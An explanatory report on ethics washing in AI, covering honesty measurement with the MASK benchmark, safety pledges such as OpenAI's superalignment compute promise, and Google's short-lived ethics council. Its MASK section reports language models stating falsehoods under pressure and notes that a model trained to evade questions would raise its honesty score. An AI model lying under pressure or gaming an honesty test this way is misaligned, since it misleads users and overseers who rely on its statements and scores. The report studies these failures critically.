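# Ethics washing in AI alignment and the problem of measuring values

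## What do ethics washing and value measurement mean?

Ethics washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without doing enough to match it. In artificial intelligence, the signal may be a list of principles, an ethics board, a safety pledge or a favourable test score. The missing action is usually part of value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with the values or aims of the people it serves or affects. For example, a hospital wants its chatbot to give patients sound advice and to say when it has no reliable answer. A chatbot trained only to keep patients chatting would serve a different aim, however fluent it was.

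Outsiders can rarely see whether a company has done the work behind its ethical claims, partly because values have no natural unit. Nobody can measure a model's honesty or fairness directly, so companies and researchers measure something else that they hope correlates with it. Many public claims about ethical AI rely on these substitute measures.

### Where the term came from

"Whitewashing" meant covering up faults by the 17th century, and Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to criticise companies that advertised an eco-friendly image they had not earned. "Ethics washing" applies the same criticism to an unearned ethical image. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, likens it to getting "a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor" and thinks most people now know the word.

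The term "ethics washing" entered AI policy in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May that year. Wagner argued that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy option for governments that could not or would not legislate. One of Wagner's examples is a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI company, stressed how ethically the company acted. DeepMind was then in a scandal over sharing 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for it. Another example is the European Commission's plan to write AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for the Charter to be implemented, since a right restated as ethical guidance gives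 a wronged person no legal recourse.

The Commission published its guidelines in April 2019, and the charge of ethics washing came from inside the group that wrote them. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines* (2019), counted 26 industry representatives and four ethics experts among its 52 members. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automated identification by facial recognition. The final text is non-binding and contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

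Metzinger argued that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time", which the mathematician Olle Häggström quoted with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The evidence for that motive comes mostly from people who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, and the lobbyist she held responsible would not comment. Not every cut came from industry. Klöver and Fanta report that two academic members threatened to withdraw unless a passage on long-term risks was removed. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extracts from *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger even called the resulting guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", though the best guidelines available can still help delay a law.

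### Behaviour or intention

Metzinger defines ethics washing by motive, as companies talking about ethics in order to delay regulation. Other writers apply the term to a company that fails to do what it said it would, whatever its reasons. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, searched an academic database in April 2024 and found only 20 English-language documents that used the term, 15 of which defined it. All the definitions fit the schema "signaling about ethics plus X", where X is an intention or a behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal. The intention might be to win good publicity or forestall regulation, and the behaviour might be exaggerating one's conduct or falling short of one's stated principles. Because the signal is necessary in either case, a company that behaves badly but advertises nothing about ethics is not ethics washing,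 even though it may do more harm than one that boasts.

Biddle and colleagues adopt the behavioural version because outsiders can observe behaviour, and this report uses "ethics washing" in that sense from here on. A company that publishes principles for cynical reasons but keeps to them is not ethics washing. A company with sincere and thoughtful ethics staff still is if the rest of the organisation ignores them, and Biddle and colleagues go on to build a test for whether an ethics office has any power. The behavioural version also makes it unnecessary to decide which ethical theory is right, since it compares a company's conduct with that company's own signals. The drawback is that a company can easily meet this standard by making modest promises, such as promising only to obey the law.

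Biddle and colleagues leave the word "sufficiently" in the definition mostly open, but they suggest weighing how far conduct departs from the signal and how much harm may follow. A small overstatement may be mere exaggeration. Overstating how strictly a company tests for bias is more serious when its product can lead to a false arrest. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) calls the opposite error "ethics bashing", which means dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused the word.

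### Putting a number on honesty

Suppose a company says that its model is honest. Honesty is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, took this vocabulary from the social sciences because, they argue, people who build computer systems tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing. Researchers operationalise honesty by specifying what they will observe and count as evidence of it. The result is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing they care about.

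Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that counting true answers to factual questions, an easy way to measure honesty in a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), mostly measures knowledge. They treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. Accuracy is whether that belief matches the truth, and honesty is whether what the model states under pressure matches its belief. One of their test facts is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that gives that figure when asked neutrally, then drafts a press statement putting the rate below 5%, is accurate but dishonest. If it says 9% both times, it is honest but inaccurate.

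In their test, people write a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. The testers run it, then ask the model about the fact directly three times, adding two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the answers to these questions conflict, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. Across 27 models, all now superseded, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer who treated accuracy as honesty would have concluded that scale was making models more honest, when they were tending to lie more by the test's honesty measure.

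Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it knows or is able to do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Safetywashing means presenting gains in general capability, or work that does little for safety, as progress on safety. Reporting a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty is one example.

MASK is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers, used to compare AI models. Its honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model scores higher if it evades the question or has no stable belief to contradict. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, run by one of the benchmark's two makers, acknowledges this and puts such responses at roughly 25% to 35% across models. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, for a score of about 73%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%. At least 27 points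 of Claude's score therefore came from cases in which it evaded the question or had no clear belief.

The top score on the leaderboard is about 96%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives MASK scores, about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But it describes the honesty score as the proportion of honest responses. If that description is exact, the 88.3% score and the 96% score measure different things under the same name.

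Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, in this case honesty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that they could not verify directly. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree. Some evidence supports MASK's validity. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. However, MASK does not measure lies of omission, and it builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios without checking whether the model has that intent.

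Another way to check a test is to see whether its scores correlate more strongly with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that one widely reported test of social bias ranked the models more similarly to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

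A measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is Marilyn Strathern's later, general version of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks and lists some ways this happens, such as training on data that contains the test items and reporting results selectively.

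For example, a developer who wants a higher score on MASK could train a model either to be candid under pressure or to give evasive answers. Ren and colleagues hold back 500 of the 1,500 examples to catch models that have merely learned the public ones. This would not catch a model that has learned to be evasive, because it would evade the held-back examples too.

### Delegation as the common structure

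An empty promise about honesty and a poor measure of honesty are different failures, but both leave someone relying on a party they cannot properly check. LaCroix's *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) bases its account of alignment on that situation. It draws on the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who may not carry it out as the principal would want. According to LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a value alignment problem can arise whenever a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent and either the agent's objective function (the mathematical specification of what the system optimises) differs from the principal's true objective or the two have unequal information.

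LaCroix adds that a system seldom has just one principal. Some people build, deploy, use or profit from it, while others only live with its effects. Their aims can conflict, so a system that is well aligned for a developer may be badly aligned for a neighbourhood.

Predictive policing illustrates the problem of measuring values. It aims to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the system on past arrests, which reflect where police went as much as where crime happened. More patrols lead to more arrests, which in turn lead to more patrols on the same streets. The residents, who have the most reason to object, have the least access to the model.

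The public's reliance on an AI company has the same structure, with an ordinary human organisation as the agent. People want systems that respect certain values, but they can inspect only a proxy, such as a statement of principles or a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is crossed. The company knows whether and how its engineers applied those rules, and the public mostly does not. Economists call this hidden action. It allows decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice. Investors and the people affected by a product may also want different things from the same company.

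The company, in turn, relies on its model. It often trains the model to raise its score from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to rate outputs. Developers cannot read a model's internal workings well enough to confirm that it has learned what they intended, so they rely on tests. The company treats a high honesty score as evidence about its model, and the public then treats it as evidence about the company. If the score mostly tracks knowledge rather than honesty, both draw the wrong conclusion, even if nobody lied. This may still be ethics washing on the behavioural definition, provided the company advertised honesty and did too little to secure it.

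Nyrup (2026), in the book review *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, agrees entirely with this wide account's treatment of objectives and proxies but thinks that the whole stretches "value alignment" too far beyond its ordinary use. Nyrup would keep the term for mismatched objectives and treat those as one kind of delegation problem among several. This disagreement is partly about labels, as Nyrup half concedes, and the advice is easy to follow by using "delegation" for the wider class.

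Nyrup has more fundamental doubts about the analogy itself. In economics, the agent usually knows more than the principal about its own conduct and abilities. This is true of a company and the public, but it need not be true of a model and its developer, because the model may have no usable information about itself. A regulator can make a company disclose what it knows, but a developer may be looking for something that nobody involved knows yet.

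Nyrup also imagines a child who never used any of the technology but was killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Describing that wrong as a failure of delegation overlooks that she took no part in any delegation. Many people affected by AI systems are in a position somewhere between hers and a paying customer's. They never chose the company behind the system or agreed to its terms, and its published principles may be the only assurance they get.

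## How can an ethics statement take the place of alignment work?

Publishing principles costs little, but making a system follow them takes staff and computing power, and sometimes means delaying a product. If customers, journalists and lawmakers respond to the principles alone, a company gets much of the reputational benefit without doing the work. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the wording is too vague to test, because breaking a promise carries no penalty, or because officials accept promises in place of law. It can also happen when ethics staff have no power to stop a release, or when a company changes its vocabulary and some problems get overlooked.

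### Principles too vague to break

*Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) quotes two typical principles from companies like Microsoft, Google and IBM: "AI should be socially beneficial" and "AI systems should treat all people fairly". It is hard to think of a product launch that would clearly break either one, because a company can nearly always point to someone who benefits, and people disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives correct advice to 95% of English speakers and 88% of Portuguese speakers. That is unfair if fairness means equal accuracy, but perhaps not if the Portuguese speakers would otherwise have had no advice.

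In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, which people with different political and philosophical beliefs can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. At least 84 initiatives had published AI principles by then, and reviewers found that many had converged on much the same list. Mittelstadt thinks this consensus is shallow because disagreements appear only when someone has to turn a principle into a requirement. Even if everyone accepts fairness as a principle, a developer who interprets it as equal accuracy still has to justify that interpretation.

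In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) argue that principles can be useful even when they are vague. They compare principles to a constitution, which nobody criticises for failing to regulate medical appliances. But a constitution constrains people because legislatures pass detailed laws under it and courts can enforce it, and most AI principles have no comparable rules or enforcement. The usual substitutes are toolkits and checklists, but Morley and colleagues found that almost all of these are either so flexible that they allow ethics washing or too strict to suit different contexts.

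### What medicine has and AI lacks

Medicine also relies on broad principles, and they have influenced how doctors behave. Mittelstadt attributes this influence to four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty to act in their patients' best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe their main duty to shareholders, so the public's interests compete with commercial ones.

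Medicine also has a long professional history, and disasters have often forced people to write down what a good doctor does. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no similarly detailed account of good practice.

Medicine's third advantage is that ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn its principles into rules for daily work. Researchers have proposed ways to build values into technology, but have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

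The difference between medicine and computing that matters most for ethics washing is the penalty. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. The ACM and the IEEE, two of the largest professional associations in computing, can do little more than expel a member, who in most countries can keep working without a licence.

Research on professional codes suggests that enforcement matters. Mittelstadt cites a 2018 study by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, which found that the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes more generally found that merely having one had no discernible effect. Codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

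Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals also face financial pressure and that medical codes have not prevented every abuse. One of Mittelstadt's proposals is to license the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. Licensing would give engineers something to lose if they breached a code, and maybe grounds for refusing an instruction. It would not bind the executive who decides to launch, which is presumably why Mittelstadt also wants AI ethics to cover organisations and their business models. The EU has since passed the AI Act (2024), but such legal duties do not by themselves make a company's own principles enforceable.

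### Shopping, lobbying and other misuses of ethics

*Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) describes five ways organisations can go wrong between adopting principles and applying them: ethics shopping, bluewashing, lobbying, dumping and shirking.

Ethics shopping means choosing principles to fit what an organisation already does. Organisations had many to choose from, since more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in the previous two years. Bluewashing, Floridi's name for the digital version of greenwashing, includes superficial measures such as setting up a powerless advisory group. A company can easily combine the two by picking principles that suit its current practices and then advertising them. Floridi's remedies for bluewashing include metrics for the trustworthiness of AI products, but these will help only if they are valid.

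Ethics dumping means doing research elsewhere that would be unacceptable at home, then importing the results. For example, a company might train facial recognition on personal data in a country with weak privacy law and use the system in the EU, where the training would have been illegal. Ethics shirking means doing less ethical work in places or for people where it seems to bring a lower return. Floridi suggests the gig economy as a case within rich countries. Neither practice requires a public statement, so they are ethics washing only if the company also advertises its ethics. But a statement can help hide either practice, since a company may keep every promise to its users while collecting its training data under laxer rules abroad.

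Ethics lobbying means using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good and necessary legislation. Metzinger accused industry of doing this in Brussels, and Green gives two American accounts of it. An ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley found that people at industry events routinely presented ethics as the self-regulation needed to stave off government rules. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote in 2019 that the talk of "ethical AI" served an industry effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame had also worked with the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies, and thought its recommendations consistently suited those companies. Some critics replied that Ochigame's account overlooked the many scholars and activists in tech ethics who resist harmful technology.

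These accounts are decent evidence that people in the industry saw ethics as a way to hold off regulation. They cannot show that it worked, because nobody knows which laws would have passed otherwise.

Floridi defends self-regulation where there is no law yet or where the law needs interpreting. He sat on the EU expert group with Metzinger and welcomed its guidelines as a shared public standard that would make ethics shopping more obvious.

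### Ethics staff who cannot stop a launch

Some companies hire people to put their principles into practice but give them little power to do it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about this, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers also observed talks, conferences and webinars for about 40 hours. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

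Ali and colleagues use the idea of decoupling, which takes two forms. A school might adopt a teaching policy that no teacher follows, or one that every teacher follows without the pupils learning any more. AI ethics is especially prone to the second form, in which people follow rules without much result, because outcomes like fairness are hard to measure.

Most interviewees found their colleagues agreeable, but product managers controlled the schedule and resources, while ethics staff usually had to rely on persuasion. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any major change would delay the launch. Morgan (all names are pseudonyms), a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

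Performance targets made this worse. Product teams had goals for revenue or user numbers, and ethics staff had to make their case in similar terms. James, who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, but saw none during the internship. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and James had three bosses in three months.

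Speaking up carried personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company and left after realising that the job might mean becoming a whistleblower without protection. Green gives a public example from Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. Google tried to have the paper retracted, objecting that it ignored recent technical advances. Both women then left the company, and Green says they were fired.

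The interviews show how ethics work fails, but they can't show how often, because people with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to talk, or the most eager. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, claims that relatively few companies have made significant changes, which twenty-five interviews cannot establish.

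Ali and colleagues do not simply accuse the companies of ethics washing. Some of their interviewees got products changed, often by finding allies or getting involved early. A small minority described mandatory impact assessments, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Readers cannot judge whether any of the employers were ethics washing, because that requires comparing their public promises with their practice, and the researchers kept the companies anonymous.

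### When "ethics" becomes "safety"

Kate, another interviewee, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product. Changing the words can therefore help get ethical work done, but it can also narrow that work. If a hospital asks only whether its chatbot is safe, staff will check for dangerous advice about doses but may never discuss whether it should replace the nurses who used to answer the phone.

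In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, 16 (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethic", and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer and was describing the officer's previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven had "ethics" in the body text. The word was more common in publications for an academic audience, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2%).

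In the website articles of 2024, "safe", "safety" and "safely" together appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The count for "ethics" is slightly uncertain, because the yearly figures add up to 16 while the description of the individual articles implies at least 21 uses, but a discrepancy this small hardly affects the comparison.

Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment at the expense of questions about society and justice, and they conclude that there was significant ethics washing. The counts are good evidence of which words OpenAI prefers, but they are poor evidence of ethics washing, because a company that hardly mentions ethics is not signalling much commitment to it. OpenAI mainly signals a commitment to safety, so the more relevant charge would be safetywashing. Testing that charge would require looking at what the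 company did.

Work described as safety can also be ethical work, such as stopping a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal user. A word's frequency is also an unreliable guide to its meaning. In Wilfley and colleagues' data, "policy" reached 143 uses in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The study covers only one company, so it is hard to tell whether 3.8% is unusually low. A drug company might also write "safety" far more often than "ethics".

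A better test of narrowing would be which problems get staff and money. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) mentions existing work on bias, discrimination, economic disruption and overreliance, so those subjects were still present although the word "ethics" was gone. But it gives a figure for computing power only for work on controlling future systems much smarter than people.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

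On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

This is much more specific than a promise to be socially beneficial, but it leaves a lot open. The pledge covers a fifth of the compute "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. The announcement has no schedule. It is also unclear how much would go to the new team, because OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

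The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

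Kahn's sources were anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing the paperwork. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

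Falling far short of 20% after ten months does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% by the time it closed. If the company meant to leave most of the total until the fourth year, almost any allocation would have been on schedule.

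The refused requests and the closure are harder to explain away. OpenAI had called the problem critical to its mission, yet it refused its main team's requests for chips and disbanded the team with more than three of the four years remaining. Under the behavioural definition, this looks like ethics washing unless OpenAI devoted comparable computing power to the same problem elsewhere.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, wrote that safety work needed to "match the stakes of each new model", and described an approach that relied more on testing the models then in development. Kahn quotes no figure for computing power from either of them.

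The company also said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them separate. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The interviews by Ali and colleagues lend the idea some support, since ethics staff who worked apart from product teams struggled to influence them. But by August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Breaking up the team also made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single budget to compare with the 20%.

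## How can outsiders tell a real commitment from an empty one?

Kahn could report on OpenAI's computing pledge only because half a dozen insiders agreed to talk. Outsiders usually have only a company's public statements, its disclosures about its organisation, and the products it releases. Biddle and colleagues designed their framework for people who are neither AI experts nor insiders. They built it to detect one common form of ethics washing, the symbolic ethics office, which claims to promote ethical values but doesn't affect what the organisation does.

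In this framework, an ethics office is any part of an organisation that works with other parts, including research and development, to align AI with ethical values. The framework concerns the office's power rather than its members' character.

### Power inside an organisation

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. To apply this to departments, Biddle and colleagues use strategic contingency theory, which David Hickson and colleagues set out in 1971. Under this theory, a department has power when other departments' work depends on what it does. A hospital's pharmacy has power in this sense because the wards could not treat patients for long without it, whereas treatment would continue as before if the hospital closed its art committee.

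A department has power only if it copes with uncertainty, is hard to replace and is central to the organisation. Each condition is a matter of degree, so a department that meets all three to some extent has some power.

An AI company cannot be sure how a system will affect people, how customers will use it or how regulators will react. An ethics office deals with that uncertainty when it influences what the company builds and releases. An investigator could look for specific requirements the office has given engineers, such as a ban on a data source, and check whether the office justified them by the company's stated values.

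An ethics office is hard to replace if no other employee or contractor could easily do its work. Its members would need to understand ethics, know enough about AI to notice which technical choices could hurt someone, and work well with engineers under time pressure. Outsiders can look for evidence of this in staff qualifications and job descriptions, especially if they show tasks that no other department performs.

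An ethics office is central to a company only if its work connects with that of many other departments and the main business would suffer quickly if the office stopped working. It could become central by approving projects, placing ethicists in product teams or running compulsory training. The best evidence is a rule that certain projects need the office's approval, along with records showing that it has refused some and that other departments complied.

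Companies rarely have a business reason to give an ethics office this much power. Biddle and colleagues name three sources of pressure that could create one: customers and the public, governments, and people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or engineers who might quit. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires assessments of high-risk systems before they go on sale, so a company that wants to sell them has a reason to listen to whoever handles the assessments.

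Even a powerful office does not rule out ethics washing. It may be too small to check more than a few of the company's products. It may require an ethical review of every system but let some skip it when a deadline is close. Or people engaged in misconduct may have co-opted it, so that it makes researchers obtain consent from their subjects while covering up something worse. To catch these cases, the framework adds questions about the office's budget, the size of its staff relative to the research teams, who can fire them, and whether employees may criticise the company freely.

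The framework is less clear about offices with very little power. An office might do some good just by putting up flyers about social responsibility, if researchers who read them considered harms they would otherwise have missed. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen but still class such an office as performative. Yet flyers that change what researchers do are a form of power under Dahl's definition, though not under strategic contingency theory, since nobody's work would stop without them. An investigator who finds a weak office may have to judge how much influence is enough.

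### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2019), named eight members. They would consider some of the hardest questions raised by the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Luciano Floridi, who counts powerless advisory groups as a form of bluewashing. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a report on the discussions.

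The members of Google's AI council were unpaid, and the company's research teams were free to ignore their advice. Walker said at a conference that the council would have no set agenda and no power to veto projects, but that its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

Critics immediately objected to two of the council's members. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google's staff had recently protested against Google's work on drone footage for the US military. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and opposed LGBTQ rights. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that more than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove James. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had ever met.

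On paper, the council fails all three conditions. It had no say over projects, so it could not have managed uncertainty for anyone else. Google evidently thought it replaceable, since it promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" when it announced the council's end. The council could hardly have been central with only four meetings a year. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* quotes a dozen experts, including Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, who thought four meetings a year unlikely to change the course of research or products. Another, Sam Gregory of the organisation Witness, said that such a group needs the authority to say no to projects.

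Biddle and colleagues think that closing the council would not have disrupted Google's work even if the council had run for longer. This is plausible, but the council's closure after nine days is weak evidence for it, because closing even a panel with a veto would disrupt nothing if the panel had not yet met. The council's terms are better evidence, since Google set them before the controversy began.

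It is harder to settle whether Google was ethics washing. A symbolic office is ethics washing only if the company claimed more for it than it could do. Google said openly that the council had no veto, which narrows the gap between what it claimed and what the council could do, but a body whose advice nobody had to follow could do little to keep the company honest. The council was also only part of Google's arrangements, so a judgment about it does not cover the whole company. Walker described it as a complement to internal structures, and The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) contrasts it with a board that survived.

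Other companies' boards have lasted longer, with mixed results. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding. It also describes the ethics board at Axon, which sells Tasers to police forces. That board operated for three years, until Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it and nine of its eleven members resigned. A board's longevity is therefore an unreliable sign of commitment, since Axon's board far outlasted Google's and Axon still bypassed it on the kind of decision it existed to discuss.

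A weak board can make a company less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it, which is especially bad if the board can make only superficial checks.

### What silence can show

Joanna Bryson, another member of Google's council, was disappointed that the company could not explain why it had chosen its members, according to The Register (2019). Biddle and colleagues would count this against Google. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer critical questions about them in good faith. Outsiders have good reason to believe the company if it can show that its ethics office is genuine and has power, and reason to suspect ethics washing if it refuses to answer or replies with marketing material. A company that never advertised its ethics may not have this duty, and outsiders may learn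 nothing from its silence.

Google later promised to double its AI ethics team. A year on, it declined to say whether it had changed its process for reviewing research papers, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Alex Hanna, a former team member, called the process "arbitrary". Dylan Baker, another former member, said that giving the team more money was "not changing the power dynamics at all".

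Google's refusal to answer is weak evidence against it, because companies also keep quiet over lawsuits, employees' privacy or ordinary caution. Biddle and colleagues call the inference from silence defeasible, meaning further evidence can overturn it. Good answers can also mislead, since a large company can pay someone to write thoughtful replies about an office that does nothing. Answers are stronger evidence when they come with documents that an outsider can check, such as a list of projects the office has refused.

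Biddle and colleagues admit that their framework does not produce a score and that deciding which signs are sufficient takes judgement. They also admit that a company without an ethics office can still be guilty of ethics washing, or can take ethics seriously through its general culture. Because they leave open how far a company's conduct may fall short of the commitment it signals, two investigators could agree on every fact about an ethics office and still disagree about whether it is ethics washing.

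### Cheap and costly signals

Principles, job titles and polite replies are cheap signals, because a company can produce them with little money or time whether or not it means them. A costly signal takes real money or time. It is informative when it costs an uncommitted company so much more than a committed one that only the committed one would send it.

Suppose two companies sell chatbots to hospitals. One has worked hard to make its chatbot safe and the other has not, but buyers cannot tell which is which. Being trusted is worth $10 million to either company. Publishing principles costs each $1 million. Letting an independent panel of doctors block releases costs the careful company $4 million, because the panel finds little to fix, but it costs the careless one $15 million in delays and repairs. The table shows what each company would gain, in millions of dollars, if buyers trusted any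 company that took the step.

| Step | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish principles | 10 − 1 = +9 | 10 − 1 = +9 |
| Let a panel block releases | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

If buyers trusted any company with principles, the careful and the careless company would both publish them, and buyers would learn nothing. Once buyers realise this, they will trust only a company that accepts the panel. The careful company still gains by accepting it, while the careless one would lose, so only the careful company will accept and buyers can tell the two apart.

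The difference between the two companies' costs matters more than the total. An ethics conference that cost each of them $8 million wouldn't show which one was careful, because both would still come out $2 million ahead. The value of trust also matters. If a big public contract raised it to $20 million, the careless company would gain $5 million by accepting the panel. Accepting would then no longer show that a company had been careful, although the panel would still force the careless one to fix its chatbot.

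Real decisions are harder to interpret. According to MIT Technology Review, Walker said in 2019 that Google had chosen not to supply face recognition technology because people could misuse it. This presumably cost Google some sales, but the company may also have wanted to avoid a scandal or expected the product to earn little. Google also dropped a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video after employees objected. Its leaders may have come to share the objection, or they may have feared losing engineers.

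The behavioural definition doesn't depend on a company's motive, but knowing the motive helps outsiders predict what the company will do next. A company that gave up a contract only because its staff protested may sign a similar contract once those staff have left.

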